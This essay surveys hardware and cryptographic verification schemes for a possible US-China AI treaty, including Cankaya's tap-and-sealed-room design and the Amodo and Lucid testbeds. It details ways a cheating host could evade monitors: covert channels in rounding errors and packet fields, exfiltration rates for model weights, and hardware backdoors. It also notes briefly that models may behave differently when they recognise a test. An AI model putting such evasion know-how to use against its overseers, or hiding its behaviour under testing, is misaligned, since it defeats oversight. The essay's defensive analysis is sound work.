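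ETSI responded to the research with new ciphers, which it also kept secret at the time. Murgatroyd said governments had strongly recommended the secrecy. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* notes parallels between TEA1's shortened key and one of the replacements, TEA7, but treats it as debatable whether either is a backdoor.

The TETRA case is evidence mainly about ciphers, for which Kerckhoffs's principle works best, so it cannot settle whether designers should publish the layout of a sensor mesh. It does show how hard it is to keep a design secret from someone who has the device, since three researchers recovered the design using a second-hand radio. A state hosting thousands of verification devices would have far more money, more devices to study and a much stronger reason to try.

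### When one state learns of a weakness first

Even people who oppose secret designs may keep a newly found weakness quiet for a while. Midnight Blue gave TETRA's users more than a year and a half to prepare before publishing its findings, and chose not to release working attack code. Knodel (2026) argues in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. During the wait, somebody has to decide who gets an early warning.

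The public learned in December 2026 that the US government had received such a warning months earlier. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, and some intelligence officials feared that China could steal it.

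On 2 December, the NSA publicly told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics designed to withstand quantum computers (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Officials said there was no immediate threat and did not publish the details. Some companies already knew more. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing but could not yet share everything (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). He advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two of the most common kinds of encryption.

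Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The centre's chief technology officer confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid but would not name the affected algorithms.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. The weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards, and both companies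 plan to move their systems to these standards by mid-2027.

This kind of delay makes sense because a replacement already exists, and publishing the methods before people have switched to it would help attackers more than defenders. The companies handled a less dangerous discovery differently. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes new attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack threatened a system in use, so Anthropic could discuss both openly.

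A verification programme could publish flaws found in prototypes but withhold flaws in installed devices until engineers had fixed them. This is much easier to justify than classifying the whole design, because the secrecy has a specific purpose and an end date. But a repair that required new hardware might take years, so designers would have a strong reason to make the signature method replaceable from the start.

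But a treaty partner also depends on the devices. Suppose that in the summer of 2026 the United States and China had already been using verification devices that signed their reports with one of the affected methods. The US government would have known about the weakness months before any public warning. With enough computing power, it might have been able to forge reports from devices in its own data centres while China continued to believe them. Even if the US had forged no reports, China would have had difficulty confirming that afterwards.

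The advantage might also have been brief. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI companies. Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, opposes slowing the research because rivals could make the same discoveries. If she is right, a government that kept a flaw in a verification device secret might have a rival that had found the same flaw and also kept it secret. Each could then be relying on reports that the other could forge.

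IFP wants CAISI, one of the two US bodies that received the companies' early warning, to co-lead the verification consortium. A Chinese host deciding whether to install the consortium's devices would want to know whether it would learn of a serious flaw when Britain did or only when everyone else did.

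## The case for developing the hardware jointly with China and others

If Chinese engineers had helped look for flaws in the hardware, a Chinese host would depend less on American warnings. A government's own experts can better judge whether a device is safe to install if they helped decide what it should do and spent months trying to break it. Reviewers who receive a finished design may not learn which alternatives the designers rejected or which parts still worried them.

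Early involvement also makes a rival less likely to refuse the hardware late, when a refusal is most damaging. Suppose that replacing a disputed circuit takes six years, the middle of the range implied by Petrie and Aarne's estimates. Suppose also that working with China from the start adds two years but rules out a refusal. Working alone is then faster on average only if the chance of a refusal is below one in three. The argument is weaker for software, which engineers can replace quickly.

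Finally, joint development could build relationships that a treaty would need. Someone in each country has to be able to explain a strange meter reading before it leads to an accusation, and engineers who have spent years working on the same device are well placed to do that. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo, which is building a pilot system with network taps, cites as a model the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests.

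### Is verification a suitable subject for rivals?

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four possible areas of joint research. It rates verification mechanisms and shared protocols as less challenging to cooperate on than shared infrastructure or tests of what AI models can do. Measuring how much computing a training run used, for example, does not involve national secrets about biological or nuclear weapons, while testing for dangerous capabilities can.

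Joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do harm. The first two risks seem small for most verification research, because a device that confirms a claim about a model reveals little about how to build a better one. Exceptions include mathematical methods that might uncover properties of a model its developers did not know about. Partners can also agree in advance to limit what information a device can collect. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew over each other's territory using only certified sensors of a set resolution, and the observed country could inspect the aircraft first or supply its own.

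The risks of leaked secrets and deliberate sabotage are harder to dismiss. But Bucknall and colleagues think cooperation could make both sides trust the resulting mechanisms more, and so be more likely to use them. They suggest starting cooperation at the lowest possible level of the technology, since a trusted program is of little use on a chip that one side distrusts. They did not try to measure the benefits. All of them work at Western institutions, so their list of risks may leave out some that Chinese officials care about.

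Chinese scholars helped write a newer paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the US-based Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026. It draws on past cooperation to examine what the two countries could verify together, what the limits are, and how to turn a broad aim into a concrete claim that somebody else can check. An outsider could check the claim that "these chips only ran finished models and did not train new ones", but not "We are developing AI responsibly".

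The paper covers three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. A treaty might, for example, combine inspectors' visits, cryptographic proof that a particular model ran, and monitoring devices in the data centre, so that a country that cheated would have to defeat several kinds of check. Shih and colleagues also discuss how to advance research and development that both countries trust. They don't present any arrangement as ready. The mechanisms vary in maturity, and finding ones that both sides accept will take more research, testing and work with public authorities and industry.

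Two of the twelve authors, Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann, also worked on the Bucknall study, so the papers are not independent endorsements of cooperation. The newer paper matters mainly because Chinese and Western scholars agreed on a text about verifying each other's countries.

### What Chinese writers want

Dong Ting of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy makes the clearest Chinese call for joint design. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) wants scientists to start building tools that make trust less necessary. The usual advice is to rebuild trust before cooperating, which Dong rejects because Cold War arms control did not wait for trust. Dong argues that verification must be "continuous, independent and jointly designed", and as adversarial as arms control, because models change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise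 a test.

Dong argues for a share in the design on the grounds that the United States has too much control over what counts as safe. American institutions write most of the standards for American products, and Dong thinks terms such as "frontier threshold" have become tools for protecting favoured companies and justifying export controls. Beijing therefore cannot separate an evaluation system based on closed American models from the interests of the companies that make them. A Chinese safety pledge that outsiders cannot verify also does little to reassure Washington. Dong writes mostly about testing models, but also wants the kind of evidence verification hardware would produce, such as tamper-evident records of which model ran.

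Other Tsinghua scholars favor more limited cooperation. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) proposes a joint technical working group that would meet regularly to discuss testing methods, incident reports and responsible release, but it does not propose building devices together. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao advises against rushing into technical cooperation on military AI, citing a lack of strategic trust and the difficulty of verification in arms control. Sun sees much more room for cooperation on civilian risks.

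Chinese state media have also concentrated on easier subjects. In October 2026, CCTV News described two "low-hanging fruit": a channel for reporting AI incidents and measures to stop terrorists and others from misusing AI. Neither requires shared hardware. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations said the two sides had so little time in the latest talks that they mainly stated their positions and concerns. Joint design thus has some Chinese support, but it comes from scholars, and nothing in these sources indicates that Beijing would send engineers.

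### How much of the work to share

Countries can develop hardware jointly without sharing a laboratory. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which the United States and China would share selected information about new threats and good practice while each improved its own safety work. The two countries could cooperate more closely in stages, and a network tap illustrates what each stage would involve.

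The two sides could begin by exchanging requirements. The Chinese might insist that the tap contain no radio transmitter, and the Americans that it record all traffic between certain machines. This would reveal what each side fears, and an oddly specific demand might hint at an attack one of them knows how to carry out. The exchange could stop engineers from spending years on a tap the other side would never accept, though it would give neither side a reason to trust any particular tap. Amodo says that some verification tools work for several rules while others suit only one, and that it needs companies and governments to say which claims matter most.

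Even this stage requires care with language. A Chinese researcher quoted by CCTV News points out that Chinese uses one word, 安全, for both "safety" and "security". American and Chinese lists of AI risks also differ, so negotiators can agree that a device should detect a "major risk" and mean different things by it. According to Xiao and colleagues, Tsinghua's centre and the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, have worked on this problem in their unofficial dialogue, which has run for 14 rounds since 2019 and produced three reports on terminology.

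A shared specification would turn the requirements into numbers and formats. Suppose it limits the tap's reports to 1,000 bytes a day. A hidden program that used every byte to steal a trillion-byte model would need about 2.7 million years. The host could enforce the limit with its own equipment, without trusting the tap. But a 32-byte encryption key would still fit into a single report, so the host would need other protection for small secrets. Writing the specification would require each side to reveal something about its networks, but each could still build its own taps. Bucknall and colleagues mention cryptographic standards as a precedent, since countries agreed on them through international bodies and kept their own secure versions private. They also warn that states and companies often use standard-setting to advance their own interests.

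Next, American and Chinese teams could attack the same taps. Lucid Computing, a verification start-up, already runs a test site where a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Two governments could share that control. Suppose a tap has 100 flaws and each team independently finds 80. On average, both teams would find the same 64, each would find 16 that the other missed, and both would miss four. If one team hid a flaw, the other would have an 80% chance of finding and reporting it. A single missed flaw would not show that a team was hiding something, but it would look suspicious if a team missed dozens that the other found.

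Each government might still keep quiet about the 16 flaws that only its own team had found. Joint testing would also show each side some of the other's methods of attack, so intelligence agencies would probably hold back their best ones. Even so, joint testing may build the most trust for the secrets it reveals, because both governments would learn from their own people how hard the device is to defeat, and neither would have to show the other how it makes chips.

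Joint design would let engineers from both countries question each choice while it was still easy to change. The drawback is that each side would learn how the other approaches secure hardware and, if the device connects closely to an AI chip, something about the chip. But both would understand why each part is there, which helps the host with certification and the inspector with authentication. Knowing the design would not let either side confirm that a factory had followed it.

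Joint manufacture addresses that last doubt. Engineers from both countries would supervise the factory, much as Aarne and Petrie propose, and follow the finished units to the data centre. This would give the strongest assurance about the actual devices but also reveal the most about suppliers and production methods, and export controls might forbid parts of it. The partners could limit joint manufacture to a small component, such as the guarantee processor, and let each country make its own cables, cases and power supplies.

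### Leaks, delay, sabotage and bargaining

American officials would worry most about teaching Chinese engineers how to make better chips. Bucknall and colleagues accept that mechanisms built into hardware may require deep knowledge of existing chips, and that inspectors could learn about a data centre's equipment and its vulnerabilities. But they argue that some devices can work without depending on the details of the AI chip. They also cite an encouraging precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The early versions were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. This argument is strong for a network tap or a separate guarantee processor, but much weaker for changes inside an Nvidia chip.

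Joint projects can also be slow. ITER, the fusion project that several rival powers are building together, is nine years behind schedule, and Bucknall and colleagues note that private companies are on track to overtake it. A verification project with two governments and two sets of security rules could face similar delays. The partners could reduce them by making only the hard-to-reverse decisions jointly. For instance, American and Chinese laboratories could start building competing prototypes immediately while a small joint group settled the specification.

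Sabotage is a more fundamental problem. A partner could plant what Bucknall and colleagues call a verification backdoor, a hidden flaw that would let it pretend to comply. Their remedy, like Aarne and Petrie's, is open development with bug bounties. Using the same device in both countries is another deterrent, because a flaw that lets China cheat would also let the United States cheat if American engineers discovered it. But this does not work for a backdoor that requires a secret key.

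According to *If you can't trust then verify*, a LessWrong post, chips that both sides trust are probably infeasible, although adversaries can agree to physical inspection. Recent events support this pessimism. Xiao describes how China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned employees from using the model, and how Washington restricted imports of Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters on security grounds. Amid such suspicion, each side might mistake an honest error in a joint design for sabotage. The partners would need to record who proposed and approved each part, and have engineers from the other country review every contribution.

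The talks could also become a bargaining tool. China might offer engineers in return for looser chip controls, or either government might withdraw its team over an unrelated dispute. Former US diplomat Kimmel writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that past efforts turned into airings of grievances or broke down over other issues. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes keeping export controls out of the AI dialogue and limiting it to a modest exchange of technical practice, with experts alongside senior officials. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes separate technical subgroups and a structure modeled on an existing US-China military channel on safety at sea.

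Separating the subjects on paper may not be enough. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, yet Washington tightened restrictions on Chinese access to AI chips in November 2026, the month scheduled for the next round. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) argues that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political and that the same will probably be true of AI. Joint engineering cannot remove those obstacles. But if the partners agree at the start that each may keep and use the shared specification and test results, the others will still have that work if one government withdraws.

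### Other states and an international body

Third countries could host the joint work. Xiao says Chinese and American experts have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and recommends online platforms or meetings in third countries where researchers need not fear that taking part will make it harder to travel later. A laboratory for joint attack testing could also be in a third country, which would store the sample devices and record who handled them.

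Other states could also contribute engineers. Dong names Europe and Singapore as partners, while IFP wants countries with national AI institutes to build technical capacity for verification together. A third team of attackers would make it harder for either superpower to keep a flaw secret. In the network tap example, a third independent team that also found 80 flaws would find about 13 of the 16 known only to the Chinese team. However, Beijing might not consider an American ally independent, so the team's membership would matter as much as its skill.

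The role of an international body depends on what the treaty checks. Panda distinguishes the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, from arms control, in which the parties judge each other's compliance. An AI agency could do similar checks in the many countries that have data centres but are not leading AI development. The United States and China would probably insist on judging each other's compliance themselves, but the agency could still maintain the specification, keep the public list of genuine devices and run the test laboratory for both countries.

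The location and founders of an organisation running the project would affect whether the US and China both accepted it. China has launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which Xiao reports some in Washington see as an answer to Pax Silica, a rival US initiative. If either country's organisation took charge of the hardware, the other country would object for much the same reason as it would to a device its rival had built alone.

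## The case for each side using its own devices

Who builds a device matters less if the two sides do not have to share one. The host and the inspector could each use their own equipment, connected so that neither can deceive the other. The fullest account of this idea is Cankaya's (2026) *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Cankaya asks experts to point out mistakes in the draft, and wants researchers to put much less effort into processors that two rival states could both trust.

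### The argument against a shared processor

Cankaya assumes that the host's government may be working with all its domestic companies to break the agreement secretly, and that the inspector's government may be working with its own companies to steal models. Each side therefore has to distrust any chip it did not make and assemble at home, even after inspecting it. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip without adding any circuitry, so a clean inspection would not rule out sabotage.

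Even a trustworthy processor would not be enough. A network tap on an optical fibre needs another chip to convert the light into bits, and whoever controls that chip controls what reaches the processor. Securing such parts well enough to satisfy even one country's security agencies takes years. Nuclear arms-control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and by Cankaya's account they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

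The security features already in AI chips do not solve the problem. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop report, points out that confidential computing requires trust in the chip's designer and manufacturer, and in how they manage the keys. Changing the chips would take years. Cankaya wants equipment that states could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, using parts already in production.

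The equipment does not have to be perfect, because a state that cheats while staying in a treaty does not want to get caught. Under a rule that Cankaya borrows from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. If a state would lose 20 times its expected gain by getting caught, a detection chance above 5% is enough to deter it.

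### One request, from tap to verdict

Suppose someone asks a chatbot in a Chinese data centre a question, and American inspectors later want to check that an approved model answered it. The question and the answer both pass through an American network tap. The tap is too simple to detect where one answer ends and the next begins, so it cuts all the traffic into slices and computes a hash of each. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the data changes, and nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash alone. The tap sends out only the hashes, without timestamps, because the last digits of a timestamp could hide a message. Each side instead records when each hash arrives.

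The fibre carrying the hashes splits in two, so the Chinese host receives exactly what the Americans receive. The host can recompute the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and confirm that the tap sent nothing else. It stores the traffic and writes a manifest listing the hashes for each answer. The Americans now have a record of the traffic that the host cannot change, though they cannot read the traffic itself.

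Later, the Americans choose some hashes at random and send the list back over a one-way link. The host has to feed the matching traffic, the model and the settings it used into a sealed room inside the data centre. The room contains at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Each cluster reassembles the slices, checks them against the hashes and reruns the model to see whether it gives the same answer. It then applies the treaty's rules, for example by checking that the model is on the approved list.

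The room releases a result only if the clusters agree; otherwise, the two sides have to investigate. One honest cluster is therefore enough to stop a false verdict, but a dishonest one can also block a true verdict. If everything is in order, the result can contain only the challenged hashes. If the host cannot produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. If the model gives a different answer the second time, the host may have lied about its settings or something may have broken.

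Re-running a large model quickly takes powerful AI chips, which are too complex for either side to secure fully. Cankaya therefore uses a small, simple device, trusted by its owner, to control them. The device sends the question to the fast chips, withholds the host's claimed answer, and compares the two answers at the end. A compromised chip cannot copy an answer it hasn't received, so it can pass only by doing the calculation. The inspector could even use the same kind of chip as the host. Baker and colleagues, however, warn that a hardware backdoor could compromise such tests, and suggest also converting the host's code to run on the inspector's own hardware.

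### The parts that both sides inspect

A false output from one side's processor does little harm if the other side receives the same data and can check the output. Both sides therefore need to inspect the parts that determine where the data goes. These parts can be very simple. The most basic optical splitter is made by fusing the glass cores of two fibres together. It has no circuit or program that could contain a backdoor, and an inspector can examine the joint under a microscope. A one-way link can have a laser only at the sending end and a light sensor only at the receiving end. If the parts are easy to swap, either side can remove one without warning and take it to a laboratory.

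To remove any signals hidden in the light or its timing, the host passes the tap's output through its own equipment, which turns the light into an electrical signal and then into fresh light. This could let the host alter the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the fresh signal to the American tap, which compares it with what it sent.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, whose lead author is also Cankaya, applies the same approach to a gateway between a data centre and the outside world. Network messages contain numbers that the sender can choose freely and use to hide information. Someone who chose between two port numbers for each of 1,000 requests per second could send about 10 megabytes of hidden data a day. The gateway overwrites such numbers with random ones, but whoever picked the random numbers could hide a message in them too.

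The two sides therefore generate the numbers together with a cryptographic coin flip. Each side picks a number and commits to it by sending a sealed version that it cannot change later. Then both reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. If the host picked 1011 and the inspector 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side can steer the result, because each committed before seeing the other's number. Each side's own device then monitors the gateway's output to confirm that the gateway used the right numbers.

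The gateway paper estimates that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months. Engineers already use splitters, hashing chips and traffic-cleaning devices elsewhere, but the complete gateway still needs testing, including by specialists who try to defeat it.

### Secret processors and open rules

This design would let the United States use a classified processor in its tap. The Chinese host would certify the tap by checking everything it sends out, without reading the design. The Americans would have authentication because they made the tap themselves. The NSA could strengthen the processor without explaining its methods to China, and Chinese agencies could do the same with theirs. Unlike with a shared device, each government would also have a good reason to fix every flaw it found.

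The two sides would still have to share the rules for how their devices work together, because the host can recompute the hashes only if it knows the hash function and exactly where each slice begins and ends. These details affect security. AI models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, typically chosen from a set of about 200,000. If each hash covered one token in a predictable format, the inspector could hash every possible token and read the host's answers by matching the hashes. To prevent this, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* suggests putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many messages together. Its specification would be fully open source.

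The clusters also have to produce the same verdicts even though they run on different hardware and software. Both sides therefore have to define a violation precisely enough for their engineers to program the definition separately. Secret tests are difficult under this arrangement, because the host's cluster could not confirm the result of a test it could not run.

The cryptography is shared too. If a host secretly learned how to make two different records with the same hash, it could later replace forbidden traffic with innocent traffic, and every cluster would accept the replacement. Separate processors would not prevent this, so the problem of when to warn a treaty partner would remain.

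Baker and colleagues instead suggest that all parties use the same simple, open-source design for taps and sensors, which the parties would vet together and perhaps develop jointly. For the analysis, they propose "trusted clusters", in which the inspector supplies, guards and operates the computers while the host controls the outer room and limits what leaves it. This is close to Cankaya's sealed room, except that the host has no cluster of its own to check the answer. They also mention running the same calculation on devices from several suppliers, which can expose a backdoor unless the suppliers have coordinated. They think it may be best to open some details to public vetting and keep others confidential, so that a cheater has to worry about unknown checks as well as known ones.

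*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, describes a scheme that combines narrow-purpose devices with a "mutually verified data center" for private computations. The rivals would have to agree on a whole facility, which is much more hardware than they would have to agree on under Cankaya's design. But Cankaya's design suits the United States and China better than most countries, because a country that cannot make its own processors would have to rely on an ally's.

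### Getting the same answer twice

The clusters can check an answer exactly only if they can reproduce it exactly. AI chips round numbers as they calculate, so results can differ slightly depending on the order of additions. If inspectors tolerate these differences, a host can hide information in them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a host could hide about 0.1 bits per token. A data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could then leak 40 million bits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is the worst case, where the host controls every answer and runs all the chips at full capacity.

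Cankaya's solution is to record how the chips rounded numbers. The method in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) uses software on an ordinary processor to imitate every rounding step on the AI chip. The host has to report details such as the type of chip, the software versions and how many requests the chip handled together.

A reader of the online version of the draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, objected that exact repetition would require freezing or constantly revalidating every layer of software, which would slow honest work too. Cankaya replied that common software for running finished models already gives identical results under fixed conditions, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek has made its V4 model's software fully repeatable. The reader accepted this for finished models but not for training. Cankaya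 agrees that training is a different problem and would start with finished models, relying on audits after training until better methods are ready. A treaty meant to stop secret training runs would therefore need other checks in the meantime.

Imitating an AI chip is also slow. An expert told Baker and colleagues that it takes about 10,000 times as much computing and is practical only at very small scales. Random sampling would reduce the computing needed. If each cluster re-ran one request in a million, it would need about 1% of the data centre's computing power. In one of Cankaya's examples, 200,000 chips answer 17 billion requests a day, so each cluster would check 17,000 of them. If every check passed, this would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.02% of that day's requests broke the rules.

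### Finding out who cheated

A mismatch does not show who cheated, or whether anyone did. Cankaya says a cosmic ray flipping a bit or software misjudging an unusual case could also cause one. The third party's cluster may not settle the matter either. If its result supported China's account, American officials could suspect that China had compromised the cluster.

Even if only one check in 10,000 gave a false alarm, inspectors running 10,000 checks a day would get about 365 false alarms a year, and a few real violations could easily be mistaken for them. Another objection from the online discussion was that a cheater could stay within the normal error rate until inspectors learned to ignore the alarms. The risk is greatest when AI software has to judge what a model was used for, since that is less clear-cut than checking whether the model is on a list.

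Cankaya wants engineers to identify the usual causes of false alarms before anyone relies on the system. The two sides would also agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends with a finding of either error or malice. The draft does not design these investigations and treats them as partly a political question. The two sides would need a limit on faults, because a dishonest cluster could send its owner one bit of secret information each time it deliberately failed to agree.

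### Leaks, guards and cost

Computers can leak information through radio waves, sound and power lines. At the main data centre, the inspector worries that the host could use such leaks to send out forbidden results without passing the tap. Cankaya thinks it is much more realistic to keep these leaks below about 1,000 bits per second, using shielding, filters and jamming, than to eliminate them. At that rate, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years.

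The sealed room needs stricter protection because the inspector's programmable computers handle the host's model and customer data there, and even a few leaked bits could matter. The room might hold only three server racks, which would make it easier to guard than a whole data centre. But putting a room in every data centre creates more places for leaks, while sharing one would require hosts to send their secrets out of the building. Cankaya leaves this choice open. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* rates re-running outputs as "probably" possible to implement securely with a year's notice, but expresses uncertainty about whether hidden channels could be kept below 1% of traffic.

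The design also depends on guards to monitor continuously who enters the data centre, which equipment they touch and whether anyone has moved a cable. Cankaya suggests inspection teams whose members come from different backgrounds and watch one another. How to install and power the devices securely is still an open question. A reader argued that the two sides would also need a mutually trusted way to track chips, so that neither could build hidden data centres. Cankaya agreed but called this a separate problem, more political than technical.

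Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept the system only if it costs less than 10% of what the hardware it monitors costs, and ideally less than 1%. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* calculates that the hard drives needed to store a year of outgoing traffic from 100,000 chips would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost, even if the traffic were stored in a very wasteful format. Guards, shielding and sealed rooms would cost extra.

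Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the sealed room unnecessary. They let the host prove mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model's weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that anyone can check such a proof without trusting the hardware, but that producing one takes a lot of computation. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass through a fairly small model. Sampling helps here too, since 100 chips out of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. But the proofs work with whole numbers, and researchers do not yet know how much computation it would take to make them reproduce an AI chip's rounding exactly.

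## What existing projects publish and what they keep back

Almost all the proposals described so far are public, so a Chinese engineer can read them as easily as an American one. But to test a device by building and attacking a copy, a laboratory needs the circuit designs and source code, or at least a specification exact enough that two teams working from it would make devices that behave identically. Few projects have released that much detail, mostly because the devices do not exist yet.

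### Reports and specifications

The flexHEG researchers committed to full openness in *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (September 2024). The ARIA-commissioned reports followed in 2025, but Petrie and Aarne's technical report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), still lists the tamper-evident enclosure and the guarantee processor as future projects. A rival can therefore study and object to the design options, but cannot yet build the device and try to break it.

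The main reports from RAND, Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are public too. Baker and colleagues' RAND working paper and Oxford's *Verification for International AI Governance* are research reports rather than building instructions. Cankaya has revised MIRI's working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, once in response to comments. The draft includes parts that nobody has made. One is a device that rewrites the free fields in network messages, using logic wired into an FPGA (a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture). The most advanced precedent for this device is a reprogrammed network switch. The draft also leaves open how many network packets each hash should cover.

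*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* comes closer to a design that others could build. It places the gateway just inside the point where a data centre decrypts incoming traffic, describes the two stages each packet passes through, and marks which components each side has to rely on. Engineers could start from this, but would still have to write the chip's logic and settle details such as the number of packets per hash.

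### Amodo's measurements

Amodo Design is building its pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 servers. The pilot combines network taps with DiFR, a method that checks answers by re-running them and allows for small numerical differences. So far the firm has published experiments on individual parts of the system. *Network Traffic Hashing* is written as a lab notebook, a format the firm hopes will speed up its work and bring better feedback. The notebook names the processor, network card and software, so another team could repeat much of the work with equipment already on sale.

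The experiment tested whether an ordinary server could hash everything on a link carrying 400 billion bits per second. The fastest methods kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, but none kept up with the smallest packets, which can arrive at a rate of about 595 million per second. Even with large packets, the method could require a server for every link, and Amodo doubts that this would be acceptable in a data centre with more than 10,000 links to monitor. Amodo expects that some verification plans will need FPGAs or custom chips, but it has not yet built an FPGA prototype.

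Amodo also calculated how long the hashes have to be, and rules out anything shorter than 128 bits. If a hash has *N* possible values, two packets will share a hash after about √(π*N*/2) packets on average. For a 64-bit hash this is 5.4 billion packets, which a link full of the smallest packets would carry in nine seconds. For a 128-bit hash, the same link would take about 1,200 years.

Outsiders can use results like these to find problems. At 16 bytes per hash, the busiest link would generate more than 800 terabytes of hashes a day. A reader pointed out that Amodo could combine the hashes into a tree, in which each level contains hashes of the level below, and store only the top hash. The host could recalculate the other hashes from the original traffic, which it would have to keep anyway.

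A host might have a more serious objection to the two leading methods, SipHash and AES-GMAC, because both use a secret key. If only the inspector's device holds the key, the host cannot forge records, but it also cannot recompute the hashes to confirm that the tap is sending nothing else, as the gateway design requires. Giving the host the key would restore this check, but neither method is designed to stop someone who has the key from finding two packets with the same hash. BLAKE3, which needs no key, kept up only with very large packets of 9,000 bytes. Because Amodo published the comparison, engineers can debate this problem before anyone installs a tap.

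Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a way to confirm that a server has no hidden model or data in its memory. The inspector sends a short starting number, from which the server calculates enough numbers to fill its memory. The inspector then asks for the numbers at random locations and sets a deadline too short for the server to recalculate them. If the server answers correctly and on time, it must have been storing the numbers, which left almost no room for anything else.

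Amodo measured that the server's processor could perform about 40,900 hashes within a one-millisecond deadline, so it fills the main memory only with numbers that take at least 65,536 hashes to recalculate. An earlier version of the post left out part of this requirement, so its wiping times were wrong. Amodo published a correction and now estimates that wiping the memory in one tray of an Nvidia GB200 system takes 43 minutes, or more than 24 hours if the inspector also wants the disks wiped.

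Amodo describes its wiping program in some detail, but does not mention releasing the code. Its account of the H200 pilot does not name a funder or a Chinese partner, or describe a publication policy. Another team could learn a lot from what Amodo has published, but would have to write much of the system itself.

### Lucid's promise to publish failures

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, inside a government-funded research institute that the company does not name. Lucid wants to verify where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model is loaded on them.

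Lucid does not review the institute's attack plan in advance, and the two organisations agree before testing starts to publish the results even if the attackers succeed. This matters because a company that tested its own device could drop an embarrassing test or describe a failure as unfinished work. The attackers will try to replace firmware, forge the chips' signed statements, fake power readings and smuggle data through the network. Lucid has also set targets that outsiders can hold it to, such as estimating from power use how much computing took place, with an error of at most 10%, and fixing every flaw that the attackers rate as high or critical.

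At the end of the 18-month project, Lucid plans to release an open-source reference architecture, the data formats, the attack methods and instructions for installing the devices. It also promises vulnerability reports and patched firmware. It does not say whether it will release the circuit designs of its two prototypes, a server control card and a programmable network card, or how long it might keep an unfixed flaw secret. The model weights, training data, customer data and sensitive details of the infrastructure will stay private, but a rival does not need any of these to judge the verification devices.

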